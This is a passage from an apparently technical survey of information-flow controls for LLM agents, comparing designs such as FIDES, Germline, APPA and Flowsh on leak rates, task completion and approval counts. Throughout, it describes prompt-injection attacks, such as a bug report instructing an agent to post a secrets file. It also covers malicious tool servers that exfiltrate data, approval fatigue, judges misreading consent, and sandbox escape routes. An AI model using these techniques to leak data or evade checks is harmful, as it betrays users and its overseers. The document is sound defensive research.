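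Paraphrases cause most of those mistakes, and according to the paper, a fact divided among several harmless-looking messages could also get through. FlowSeal also withholds information that could be shared. In a test where the records' owner would have agreed to share them, it delivered 32.7% of the items, while the four other defences tested delivered 61.0% to 85.6%.

FlowSeal's leak rate under the collaboration attack stayed between 0.5% and 1.9% of items across three different models running the agent. In a small test of the omission attack on real Gmail and Notion accounts, 34.7% of items leaked with a defence that could only advise the agent, and none leaked with FlowSeal.

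### Does FIDES leave enforcement to the model?

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* criticises FIDES, the planner with labelled variables, claiming that its policy enforcement is "performed by the LLM backend". If that were right, FIDES would be open to the same confusion as the prompts.

The FIDES paper describes a different process, in which the model proposes a tool call and the surrounding program checks the call's labels against a policy and aborts if the check fails. Costa and colleagues call this a policy engine that enforces the policies deterministically. Persuading the model that a disclosure is routine doesn't change the labels, so it doesn't change the result of the check. The FIDES paper's description is the correct one. The critics didn't run FIDES in their experiments, so their figures aren't evidence against it.

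Model confusion could still cause a leak through FIDES if the operator configures it badly. FIDES treats user messages as trusted, so if an operator passes an outsider's request to the agent as a user message, the agent's response counts as a trusted choice. A policy that requires only a trusted choice or an allowed reader, rather than both, would then release the records to that outsider. Labelling the outsider's message as untrusted, or always requiring the recipient to be an allowed reader, prevents this leak.

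The success of the omission attack also depends on how the operator classifies sinks. In the tracked loop, every call carries the context's confidentiality label, including one that deletes a line from a shared document. The program can stop the deletion only if the operator has listed deletion as a way of sending information to the document's readers.

### Leaks inside the tool server

A release check at the tool call covers what the agent gives to the tool, but not what the tool does next. In November 2026, Aun and colleagues examined tools that do their advertised job but also contain hidden code that leaks data. The publisher's digital signature proves who released the code, but not that the code is harmless.

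In their main example, a text-recognition tool receives a salary sheet in one call and an invoice in a later one. It sends the invoice to an outside recognition service that is allowed to see invoices, but secretly includes the salary sheet. The agent's second call contains only the invoice, so the release check correctly allows it. A tool can also mix data within a single call if the agent gives it two items and the outside service is allowed to see only one.

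Limiting which servers a tool may contact doesn't solve this, because the data goes to an approved server. MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta, blocked direct transfers to an unlisted server in its stronger configurations, but every configuration let leaks like the salary-sheet one through in all three trials. Its developers designed it to control destinations and don't claim that it tracks individual items.

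Aun and colleagues propose limiting the data that the tool's code can read. Their system, Germline, keeps a copy of each tool that has never held user data. For every call, it makes temporary copies, gives each one only the items that its destinations may receive, and deletes them afterwards. If a call includes both the invoice and the salary sheet, one copy receives only the invoice and contacts the recognition service. Another copy receives both items and returns the result to the agent, but Germline doesn't deliver that copy's requests to the service.

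They ran 51 attack cases three times each and looked for planted strings at destinations that shouldn't have received them:

| Protection | Runs with a detected leak, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Signature check only | 114 |
| Labels on each tool reply as well | 108 |
| Limits on files and servers as well | 51 |
| A fresh process for every call as well | 15 |
| Germline with one copy holding all the data | 9 |
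| Full Germline | 0 |

Starting the tool afresh removes data left over from earlier calls, and running separate copies handles the mixing of data within one call. The researchers wrote the malicious tools themselves, and their detector could miss encodings it wasn't designed to recognize. Their proof doesn't rely on the detector, but it assumes that the copies are properly isolated and doesn't cover leaks through timing. Calls that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, and 31 of the 33 calls in their ordinary test session needed only one.

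An operator can't copy a tool that runs on somebody else's server. The server may store anything it receives and repeat it in a later reply, so Aun and colleagues give every reply the strictest label consistent with what the server may receive. If Alice lets a remote translation service handle both the newsletter and Bob's salary email, the translated newsletter comes back with the label {Alice, Bob}. She can't forward it to Dan, even if it contains nothing from Bob's email.

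In their test, labels based only on the current call let a remote tool leak two planted strings to a public destination. Worst-case labels, which cover everything the server might return, stopped both leaks. However, when the remote tool behaved as expected, they blocked three public posts, compared with one under the per-call labels. For remote tools, dynamic labelling therefore ends up close to a fixed classification, with one label per server.

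CaMeL has the same weakness if its operator wrongly declares that a tool keeps no state. Aun and colleagues ran a tool that received a private email in one call and repeated it in the next. CaMeL labelled the second reply public and let the agent send it to an untrusted recipient, although it blocked an attempt to send the email directly.

### Labels and checks in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Agent Framework has included the FIDES-based labels since version 1.3.0, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). As of June 2026, Microsoft's documentation described the feature as experimental and available only in Python, with a .NET version "coming soon".

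Each piece of content is trusted or untrusted, and has one of three confidentiality levels: `public`, `private` or `user_identity` (personal data and credentials). The framework joins the labels of everything the agent has read. A developer can set two limits on each sink. `accepts_untrusted: False` blocks calls from an untrusted context, and `max_allowed_confidentiality` sets the highest confidentiality level allowed in the context when the tool runs.

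The documentation describes an attack similar to the earlier GitHub one, in which a public bug report contains instructions for the agent to post a file of secrets as a comment. The agent is allowed to read the file, but reading it makes the context private. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the call before it runs. Depending on the settings, it returns an error or asks the user for approval. A developer can also turn enforcement off and log the calls the framework would have blocked, which helps find needless blocks in an existing agent.

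The framework treats unlabelled tools as untrusted according to the documentation, but as trusted according to the announcement. Both sources give public as the default for confidentiality, which is unsafe.

The framework's three levels are also coarser than the sets of readers in the research design. Suppose Alice's operator marks the product plan and the salary email private, caps `fetch_web` at public, and turns off automatic hiding of untrusted text. If `send_mail` is also capped at public, both leaks stop, but only task 1 of the four safe tasks finishes. Raising that cap to private lets all four finish but leaks the salaries to Carol in task 4. Marking the salary email `user_identity` would stop that leak but would also stop Alice from replying to Bob about his own email. As with SPA's limits on tools, no setting of these levels can distinguish task 3 from task 4, because the cap doesn't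 depend on the recipient.

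## Approving exceptions and recovering from a block

Suppose Dan, a customer, asks what Alice's new product will cost. The price is in the product plan, which only Alice, Bob and Carol may read. The release check therefore blocks any answer that Alice's assistant writes after opening the plan. The block makes sense for the plan as a whole but not for the price, which Alice is happy to tell a customer.

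Many useful tasks have to release something derived from a secret, so a rule with no exceptions would block them. *Declassification*, by Sabelfeld and Sands, gives the examples of publishing the average of a secret list of salaries and of rejecting a wrong guess at a login screen, which reveals that the password is something else.

### What an exception should fix

Declassification is the authorised loosening of a confidentiality label. Sabelfeld and Sands classify the rules for it by what information a system releases, who releases it, where in the system the release happens and when. A rule that covers only some of these can fail. For example, a policy might let a shop log four digits of a customer's card number with each purchase, without specifying who chooses the digits. An attacker could then ask for different digits each time and collect the whole number.

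Averages can leak in the same way. If a program publishes the average salary of ten people, A₁₀, and later the average of the same group without Bob, A₉, anyone can work out Bob's salary:

Bob's salary = 10A₁₀ − 9A₉

Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, define robust declassification as a property of systems whose attackers can affect neither what the system releases nor whether it releases anything. An attacker who interferes with such a system learns no more than one who only watches. In this line of code, `z` is secret and `y` is public:

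```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

An attacker who can change `x` controls whether the release happens, and one who can copy another secret into `z` controls what is released. In Alice's case, a stranger's email must not be able to trigger the message to Dan or replace the price with something else from the plan. Robustness doesn't prevent the model's own mistakes, so a release is still robust if the model picks the wrong number without outside influence.

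An exception can also start or end when a particular event occurs. Ching and Zhang (2026), in *Sound Enforcement of Dynamic Release Information Flow Policy*, describe an auction in which the highest bid becomes public once bidding closes, and a shop that may use a card number only until the payment is complete. They also describe a library reader who loses access to a book on returning it but may keep notes made earlier. Their method checks a program's code before it runs, so it would suit an agent that writes a complete plan first better than one that chooses one call at a time. Ending an exception also doesn't undo an email the agent has already sent.

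For Dan's question, a narrow exception and a careless one might look like this:

| | Narrow | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorises it? | Somebody responsible for the plan | Anyone who may read the plan |
| What data? | The price | Anything in the plan |
| Which destination? | Dan's address | Any outside address |
| For how long? | One message | The rest of the session |

The operator can grant an exception by several routes, each of which relies on something different:

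| Route | What the operator trusts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves the call | The person's attention and the accuracy of the prompt | The person approves out of habit or misunderstands the prompt |
| A fixed rule approves it | The rule and the records it checks | The rule also covers a case that nobody considered |
| A second model approves it | The model's judgement | The model misreads what the user agreed to |
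| A program or model removes the sensitive part | The redaction | The remaining text still reveals the secret |
| A separate context does the work | The isolation and the limits on what comes back | The answer is false, or is itself confidential |

### Asking a person

Users of the coding agent Claude Code accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which calls the resulting loss of attention approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless, and the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

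Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, and Anthropic ran the study to support a product change that replaces most of these prompts. Even so, an operator shouldn't assume that a person will notice one bad request among dozens of routine ones.

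Frequent prompts also encourage people to grant broad, lasting exceptions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a permission prompt. Some of these rules allow any command.

A better approval prompt can help if it shows what will happen. The text of a shell command often doesn't show this, because the command may start other programs. The shell that Kim and colleagues designed runs the command first but holds back its changes to files. If a change violates the policy, the user reviews the changes and accepts or rejects them all together. This doesn't work for network requests, because data can't be taken back once a server has received it. The shell instead blocks a forbidden request and reports its destination, and the agent can ask for permission to try again.

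For Dan's question, a useful approval prompt would include the full message, Dan's address and a note that the text came from a restricted plan. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) suggests including labels and sources because an attacker can't alter them, but leaves the design of such prompts to future work.

### Letting the planner choose what to ask

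Kolluri and colleagues also try to reduce the number of prompts. Their planner, Prudentia, extends FIDES, which hides restrictive data in labelled variables. FIDES has no access to the policies, so it may open a variable even when this will block its next step. Prudentia has access to the label of its context and the policy for each tool. Before opening a variable, it must state why it needs the contents and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

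Before opening the variable, the agent can ask the user to endorse the data, which means relabelling it from untrusted to trusted. Alternatively, the agent can open the variable without endorsement, which makes the context untrusted, and ask the user to approve each later call that the policy would block.

Suppose a harmless email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential tool call. The planner can ask the user once to endorse the email, or ten times to approve each call. If it only needs to read the email and report back to the user, it can open the email without endorsement and doesn't have to ask anything.

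Kolluri and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, running each experiment five times. They counted how many approvals each planner would have needed on the tasks it completed. These are the averages for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Approvals: FIDES | Approvals: Prudentia | Completed with no approval: FIDES | Completed with no approval: Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 23.8 | 50.3% | 42.5% |
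| o3-mini | 18.8 | 16.4 | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 36.8 | 19.2 | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 41.3 | 7.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% |

Prudentia reduced approvals most with GPT-5, the newest of the four models. With unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed 80.0% of the tasks on GPT-5 and FIDES completed 78.9%, so the reduction didn't come from completing fewer tasks. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed about three times as many approvals as FIDES, but it also completed somewhat more tasks. Its extra planning roughly doubled the cost of running GPT-4o compared with FIDES.

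The counts assume that a person approves every legitimate request and stops every attack, but Anthropic's experiment makes that unlikely. A single endorsement is also riskier than a single approved call. If the user endorses the to-do email but overlooks a hidden instruction in it, the planner may follow that instruction without triggering another approval request.

Endorsement can also weaken the protection of confidential data. The tests used the looser email policy described earlier, which allows an email if either the decision to send it is trusted or the recipient is allowed to read its contents. If Alice endorses Bob's salary email, the context stays trusted, and the planner can send the salaries to Carol without asking for approval, even if Carol isn't allowed to read them. To prevent this, an operator has to require both conditions.

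Prudentia has no equivalent option to declassify data. Kolluri and colleagues left it out because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, so they prefer to ask about each call. For Dan's question, Alice would approve one message, and the plan's label would stay the same.

### Using a rule or a second model

A fixed rule can approve routine releases without tiring people with repeated requests. For example, Alice's operator could let the assistant send the contents of a named price field to any address in the customer database. The rule would fail if an outsider could add an address to that database or if somebody entered a provisional price in the field.

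A second model can handle requests that nobody wrote a rule for. Claude Code's auto mode uses one to judge most potentially harmful actions. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. The agent therefore can't argue for its request, and an instruction hidden in a web page doesn't reach the second model directly.

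In tests Anthropic reported when it introduced auto mode, the judge blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but misread the user's consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

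In the later experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers, far more than the testers blocked. But it might not do as well on Dan's question. The judge isn't given tool results, so it can't determine whether a number in an email came from the confidential plan or a public page. A data label would record the source. The label check could then send the judge only the calls it blocks, along with the source of the text.

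### Why a redacted summary can still leak

Alice could instead ask a model to remove the confidential parts of the plan and send Dan what remains. The operator then has to trust the redaction, because once the program relabels the result as public, the release check won't block any confidential text the model missed.

Removing names and numbers often doesn't prevent a leak. Suppose a summary leaves out a new colleague's name and salary but mentions that the team's only hire this year raised its payroll by €58,000. Anyone who knows who joined the team can work out the salary.

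Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026), in *RedacBench*, tested redaction on 514 student essays, company emails and government emails. They listed 8,053 facts that a reader could learn or infer from the originals, and marked which ones each security policy made sensitive. Another model then checked which facts a reader could still infer from the redacted text. These are the ranges over eleven language models from 2025:

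| Method | Sensitive facts removed | Other facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking words and phrases | 35.9% to 51.6% | 72.8% to 85.1% |
| Rewriting once | 46.5% to 72.3% | 48.7% to 75.2% |
| Rewriting twice | 57.4% to 80.9% | 37.6% to 64.8% |

The run that removed the largest share of sensitive facts still left about a fifth of them and lost more than 60% of the harmless ones. The checking model made few mistakes on the facts with known answers, so its errors don't explain the result.

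A combination of personal details can also identify someone, even after a tool deletes the obvious identifiers. For *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) wrote artificial texts about people with realistic combinations of traits from US census data. They ran 12 anonymisation tools on the texts and had a language model try to recover the traits. A person counted as identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as an address, or enough other traits to narrow the possibilities to fewer than five people. The risk of identification was 44% when the original text gave identifiers in a standard form, and 69% when it expressed them in unusual ways. The researchers chose people who were easy to identify, so these rates are probably too high for ordinary text.

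The risk can also grow after data is released. *AgentDoxx* (2026), a study of identifying people through web searches, notes that text that looks anonymous may become identifiable as outside information accumulates.

For Dan's question, extracting the price from a named field is safer than removing everything else from the plan. A program can check that the field contains a price in a sensible range, but it can't check that a page of prose contains no clue to a secret. Extraction only works if somebody has stored the price separately and confirmed that customers may know it.

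### The ways out of a block in APPA

When a label check blocks a call, many agents receive only an error and try again. *APPA* describes a program that instead shows the agent any permitted steps that could clear the block.

Reading more data can never clear a confidentiality block, because joining another label to the context's label never adds a reader. If the assistant reads a note in another file that says "customers may see the price", that doesn't add Dan to the allowed readers. An attacker therefore can't clear the block by planting a forged note.

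The operator has to register the other ways out in advance. Which ones apply depends on the reason for the block:

| Reason for the block | Possible ways out |
|---|---|
| A recipient isn't an allowed reader | Approval of this call; a trusted transformation of the data; resolving a missing label |
| A required earlier step hasn't happened | Completing that step; an approved waiver |
| An action allowed only once has already happened | An approved waiver |
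| The call would add new restrictions to the context | Accepting the restrictions; making the call in a temporary child context |

One of the paper's test tasks requires the agent to log a legal clearance before emailing contract terms to a client. If the agent tries to send the terms first, the program can point it to the missing step.

The last row describes a warning given before label creep happens. Before the assistant opens Bob's salary email, the program can warn it that doing so will block later messages to Dan. The assistant then has to accept that restriction or open the email elsewhere.

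The program searches all combinations of the registered steps and lists the routes it finds. The paper proves that this search finds a route whenever one exists among those steps. The search doesn't cover changes outside its model, such as the plan's owner adding Dan to the list of readers.

### One approval for one call

An approval in *APPA* applies to one exact call. For the message to Dan, it works like this:

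1. The program fills in the recipient and the full text.
2. It sends this exact call to an authority, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another model.
3. It checks that the authority has the power to approve such a call. For instance, a sales manager might be able to approve messages to customers but not to journalists.
4. It sends the message and uses up the approval in the same step.

The model can't get approval to send Dan the price and then send him the rest of the plan, because the approval wouldn't match the new text. It also can't reuse the approval for another recipient. The context keeps its label {Alice, Bob, Carol}, so even a second message to Dan needs a new decision.

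The paper proves that a compromised model can't get a blocked call approved unless the operator gave the authorities the power to approve it. The model can still send a harmful request that falls within those powers, and a tired manager may approve it. Narrow approvals also mean more requests to review, so an agent that answers hundreds of customers would need a rule for routine cases, with a person deciding only the unusual ones.

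### Temporary child contexts

The agent can also do part of its work in a child context, a temporary copy of the conversation. The child inherits the parent's label as well as its text. If the child started with a public label, the agent could use it to remove the restrictions on anything the agent had already read.

For task 5, the assistant could open Bob's email in a child context and send the reply from there. The child's label becomes {Alice, Bob}, which allows the reply. The program then discards the child, and the parent's context remains public, so the newsletter can go to Dan. Discarding the child doesn't undo the reply, so the program keeps a record of it. This prevents the assistant from using child contexts to repeat an action that a rule allows only once.

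When the parent needs an answer from the child, it can fix the answer's form before the child starts. The form can include true-or-false values, numbers within limits, choices from a fixed list, and small collections of these, but not free text. In the paper's example, a support agent has a child read a public bug report and return only a ticket number, a severity and the affected component. As with the restricted answers in FIDES, an instruction hidden in the report can't reach the parent, but it could make the child choose the wrong severity.

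Putting an answer in a form doesn't make it public. A child that reads the plan and is asked for a price could instead return the product's confidential manufacturing cost, which would fit the same field. The operator has to decide separately whether the parent may treat the answer as trusted and who may read it. Unless the operator allows customers to read it, the price remains confidential and the message to Dan still needs approval.

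These contexts resemble the quarantined model in FIDES, except that a child context can call tools while it reads. They require control over what text the model receives, so an operator can't add them with a tool gateway alone.

### How APPA performed

The evaluation covers 6,600 episodes (single attempts at a task) on two benchmarks and three models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. AgentThreatBench is an existing set of 24 tasks with attacks. Bench-Corp has 20 longer office tasks. Half the episodes used a prompt that encouraged the agent to follow instructions embedded in what it read.

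APPA's protections were on in 1,320 of the episodes, and no attack succeeded in any of them. Depending on the benchmark, model and prompt, the protected agent completed 64.2% to 91% of the tasks:

| | AgentThreatBench | Bench-Corp |
|---|---|---|
| Protected episodes | 720 | 600 |
| Tasks completed with protection | 64.2% to 76.7% | 87% to 91% |
| Tasks completed without it | 83.3% to 97.5% | 88% to 93% |
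| Attacks that succeeded without it | 11.7% to 66.7% | 30% to 38% |

The protection lowered scores only slightly on Bench-Corp, but by 14 to 28 percentage points on AgentThreatBench. Some of the AgentThreatBench drop occurred because the scoring rejected correct answers on three tasks for lacking an exact phrase.

Much of the work completed on Bench-Corp depended on the agent having ways to recover from a block. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the protected agent completed 88% of the tasks. This fell to 56.5% without child contexts and to 35% when the program no longer offered the agent a plan for clearing a block. No attack succeeded in either case, so these features made the agent more useful without making it less safe in the test.

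The paper's corresponding author lists an address at Archestra, which sells agent software. The researchers also designed Bench-Corp to test their own system's features, and they wrote the policies for both benchmarks. They compared APPA with two FIDES-based setups in Microsoft's Agent Framework. Those setups completed 36% to 46% of the Bench-Corp tasks and let 26% to 35% of attacks succeed. But the policies the researchers wrote for them didn't cover exact recipients, prerequisite steps or outside approval, all of which Bench-Corp tests, so the comparison doesn't show how well a carefully configured FIDES agent would do.

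No attack succeeded in the 1,320 protected episodes, but the episodes aren't independent because they repeat only 44 task designs. If they were independent, this result would put the true attack success rate below about 0.23%, with 95% confidence. An attacker who studied a particular company's approval rules and redaction tools could also try something that none of the 44 designs includes.

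## Testing fixed and dynamic controls on the same tasks

A fair comparison, unlike the test of APPA against the FIDES-based setups, uses the same tasks, model, tools and attacker for each agent, and configures each control to provide the same protection. It then measures how much data leaked, how many safe tasks the agent finished, and how often the program asked a person for approval.

### Why a test needs all three results

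Each of these useless controls gets a perfect score on two of the three measures:

| Control | Leaks | Safe tasks finished | Approval requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block every call | None | None | None |
| Allow every call | Every leak the agent attempts | All the agent is capable of | None |
| Ask a perfect approver about every call | None | All the agent is capable of | One per call |

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* replaced FlowSeal's checker with always-block and always-allow rules, which are versions of the first two. With the always-allow rule, the agent finished a larger share of harmless tasks (79.4%) than with the real checker, but it leaked far more.

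Agents can also leak less because they do less. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi et al., 2026) tested whether agents type passwords and personal details into fake login pages, and paired each fake page with a genuine one for the same service. When the user asked the agent to log in, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked data on 31.2% of the fake pages and failed to submit anything on 6.6% of the genuine ones. When the user only asked it to sort an inbox, leaks fell to 1.8%, but failures on genuine pages rose to 88.3%. Averaging the success rates on fake and genuine pages gives 81.1% for the login requests and 54.9% for the inbox requests, compared with 50% for an agent that refused everything.

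In the paired cases, giving the agents the official web address and telling them to compare it with the link both reduced leaks and increased completed logins for five of the seven models.

Completion scores can also be misleading. Costa and colleagues found that AgentDojo sometimes gave planners credit for lucky guesses and for stopping on tasks where doing nothing was correct.

The safe tasks also have to include some that the control might wrongly block. The strictest fixed rule and labelled variables both stop the leaks in tasks 4 and 6, so both would get perfect scores if Alice's operator left out the four safe tasks, where their results differ.

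Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, make the same point about agents that use a web browser. If no safe task needs to move data between websites, a rule that blocks all such moves appears not to interfere with safe tasks. They built 28 linked test websites with 56 attacks and 56 safe tasks, 22 of which require moving data between sites. They used them to compare SPIDES, which tracks labels on individual parts of a page, with SOPGuard, which asks the user for approval before data moves from one site to another.

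In tests on five recent models, an attacker who controlled the model's output succeeded in 53.2% to 73.2% of attacks against SOPGuard and in none against SPIDES. SOPGuard's rule can't stop an agent from posting private account details in a public comment on the same site. However, SOPGuard asked for 0.22 approvals per finished task, compared with 1.84 for SPIDES, so a test that counted only approvals would strongly favor SOPGuard. A modified SOPGuard asked for approval wherever it couldn't otherwise match SPIDES's protection. With at most eight approvals allowed per task, SPIDES finished more tasks than this version on every model.

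The researchers labelled the test sites themselves, but in real use website operators would have to label their own pages. SPIDES also treats a whole website as one reader, so it can't always tell two recipients on the same site apart.

### Comparing agents at the same level of protection

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations of label-based controls made an unfair comparison. They ran the protected agent without any approvals, so every blocked call stayed blocked. The unprotected agent could do anything, as though a person had approved all its calls. Kolluri and colleagues instead measure how completion changes with the number of approvals:

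TCR@k = tasks finished with at most k approvals ÷ all tasks

TCR@k is the task completion rate when a person approves at most k blocked calls. TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent finishes unattended, and a very large k gives the share it could finish if someone approved every blocked call. The approval totals exclude unfinished tasks because agents often kept repeating a blocked call on those tasks, and a real user would have stopped them.

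The choice of attacks also affects the comparison. The recent models that Zhou and colleagues tested resisted AgentDojo's standard attacks without any label checks, so a test with those models and attacks would make an agent with no controls look as safe as one with good controls.

Zverev and colleagues therefore use a worst-case attacker, which they call Byzantine. Once the attacker's text enters a model's input, the attacker chooses the model's output, including any tool calls. The program around the model remains trustworthy and still checks those calls. If a control stops this attacker, its protection doesn't depend on how well a particular model resists injections.

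### Controlling a command shell

A shell, which runs typed commands, is especially hard to classify in advance because an agent can use it to read private files, download text from strangers and send data out. In Alice's inventory, a shell would need the worst entry in every column, and it would fail the lethal trifecta test by itself. The command `curl URL | bash`, for example, downloads and runs a script without showing which files the script will open.

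Operators often use a sandbox, which restricts a command to listed directories and network addresses. Anthropic provides one for Claude Code and says it needs both restrictions, because an agent under an attacker's control could send out the user's secret keys if network access were unrestricted, or use unrestricted file access to escape the sandbox and regain access to the network.

These lists are a fixed classification of places rather than tools. The program allows or blocks an address regardless of what the request contains. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

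Flowsh, the shell that Kim and colleagues presented around 1 December 2026, instead labels each command according to what it does while it runs:

1. The program starts the command in an isolated environment where it can reach files and the network only through monitored routes. The command's label starts as the label of the agent's context.
2. A monitor in the operating system records every file that the command opens, including through other programs it starts. A proxy, which relays all network traffic, identifies every server the command contacts. The program joins the labels of these files and servers to the command's label.
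3. Before the proxy forwards a network request, the program checks the label so far against the destination. It blocks the request if the policy doesn't allow it.
4. After the command finishes, the program checks the file changes it has held back, and either applies them or asks the user.
5. The command's output and any files it changed get the final label.

If ℓ is a label, the rule is:

ℓ(command) = ℓ(context) ⊔ ℓ(arguments) ⊔ ℓ(files opened) ⊔ ℓ(servers contacted)

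Suppose Alice's assistant runs a command that copies some lines from the product plan to `notes.txt`. The new file gets the label {Alice, Bob, Carol}. If the assistant tries to upload it to Dan's server a week later, in a new session, the program can still determine that Dan isn't an allowed reader.

Flowsh can do this because it stores the label in the filesystem's record of the file, separately from the file's name. The label therefore stays with the file when it gets a new name and across sessions and restarts, and the agent's commands can't change it. Flowsh treats a file without a label as untrusted and readable only by the user, unless the operator sets another default.

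*Tether* (2026) describes a similar monitor, which translates the low-level operations of a command into actions such as copying or uploading. In its example, an agent may upload a report while it is public. If the agent copies a confidential list of servers into the report, the report's label changes and the same policy blocks the upload. Kim and colleagues note that the *Tether* paper doesn't explain how file labels would persist across sessions.

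Flowsh is deliberately cautious. It treats opening a file as reading all of it, and it uses one label for the whole command. If a command writes a public note and then opens the product plan, the note also gets the plan's label. If the monitor fails to record a file access, Flowsh assigns the strictest label.

### The Flowsh comparison

Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with three fixed sandboxes and a simpler form of label tracking:

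| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | Allows all files and network addresses |
| Standard sandbox | Allows changes only in working and temporary folders, protects certain sensitive files, and limits the network to common development sites |
| Strict sandbox | Allows commands to read files but not change them, and to contact only sites that distribute software packages |
| Coarse tracking | Labels every shell output untrusted and secret, and requires approval for every shell command |
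| Flowsh | Labels each command by the files and servers it uses |

The researchers wrote 17 office tasks involving simulated email, calendars, Teams chats and GitHub projects. In one, the agent searches for related work and compares it with a private project. Nine of the tasks need both untrusted and confidential data.

The tests also include 19 attack cases. In eleven, the attacker tries to overwrite a protected file, such as one that runs automatically when a programmer saves work. In the other eight, the attacker tries to send private data to the attacker's server. All 19 use the worst-case attacker.

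They added Terminal-Bench 2.0, which contains no attacks, to measure the effect on ordinary shell work. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), this benchmark has 89 tasks in areas such as software engineering and data science, and automated tests check whether the agent completed each one.

Kim and colleagues ran everything three times with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. When nobody was available to approve blocked calls, the results were:

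| Control | Office tasks finished | Attacks that succeeded | Terminal-Bench tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 94.1% | 100% (51 of 51) | 77.9% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 7.7% (3 of 39) | 64.8% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0% (0 of 39) | 2.2% |
| Coarse tracking | 35.3% | 0% (0 of 32) | 21.3% |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 0% (0 of 40) | 61.8% |

The number of attacks differs because the researchers excluded runs in which the agent never read the attacker's text.

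Tracking labels during a run doesn't guarantee a better result than a fixed rule. Coarse tracking finished 18 of the 51 office runs, while the strict sandbox finished 24, and neither allowed an attack to succeed. The coarse method gives every shell output the same worst-case label, whichever files the command read, so the shell effectively has a fixed label. Without anyone to approve commands, the agent can't use the shell at all. Coarse tracking did better than the strict sandbox on Terminal-Bench, probably because most of those tasks require the agent to change files.

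The standard sandbox finished 39 office runs, nine more than Flowsh, but it let through three runs of the same attack, which overwrote a settings file for the Visual Studio Code editor. No attempt to send out private data succeeded against it, but those attempts all used the attacker's own server. A different attacker might have posted the data on one of the permitted sites, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this sandbox doesn't prevent leaks over the network.

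The difference between three successful attacks and none, in about 40 runs each, could also easily be due to chance. Flowsh's design is stronger evidence in its favor, because Flowsh checks which data a command has read before letting the command contact any server.

### Where Flowsh stopped safe work

Flowsh finished only 6 of the 27 office runs that needed both untrusted and confidential data, but it finished all 24 of the other office runs. In most of the 21 failures, the program blocked a network request or another tool call that would otherwise have needed approval.

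The share of tasks that combine these kinds of data therefore matters a great deal. If m is that share and an operator's tasks resemble the test tasks:

expected completion = (1 − m) + 0.222m

In the test, m was 9/17, which gives 58.8%. If a fifth of the tasks combined the two kinds of data, the same rates would give about 84%. This estimate is rough because the test had only nine such tasks.

Flowsh's network policy is similar to the lethal trifecta rule, since it blocks a request when the command's label is untrusted and the destination isn't allowed to read the data. But Flowsh checks which data the command has used and where the request is going, so the command can still contact an allowed reader when a fixed trifecta rule would block all outside communication.

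Like the looser email policy in the FIDES tests, Flowsh's policy lets confidential data go anywhere if everything the command has used is trusted. Kim and colleagues note that an operator can remove this permission, although the agent would then need more approvals. Flowsh finished all 15 runs that needed trusted, confidential data, but those runs don't show that it would stop an agent from sending the data to the wrong person by mistake. Kim and colleagues report successful attacks but not leaks that occur without an attacker.

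The Terminal-Bench results provide even less evidence about confidentiality, because the researchers labelled all its task files trusted and public. The results mainly show that Flowsh's monitoring still allows much ordinary programming work.

### Results with a perfect approver

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with a simulated approver that rejected every call influenced by an attack and accepted everything else. The agent asked for approval whenever the control being tested couldn't guarantee that a call was safe. With the lax and standard sandboxes, the agent had to ask about every shell command, even one that only read a file.

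| Control | Office tasks finished | Approvals per finished office task | Terminal-Bench tasks finished | Approvals per finished Terminal-Bench task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Coarse tracking | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

No attacks succeeded under any of the controls. Flowsh's completion rate on office tasks was 7.9 percentage points lower than the lax sandbox's, but it needed less than a fifth as many approvals. The reduction in approvals was much larger on Terminal-Bench, where 152 of Flowsh's 181 successful runs needed none.

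Every approval in Flowsh's successful office runs came from tasks that combined untrusted and confidential data. With the approver available, completion of those tasks rose from 6 to 21 of 27 runs. In the other six, the agent skipped a necessary step on its own, such as opening a link in a bug report labelled untrusted.

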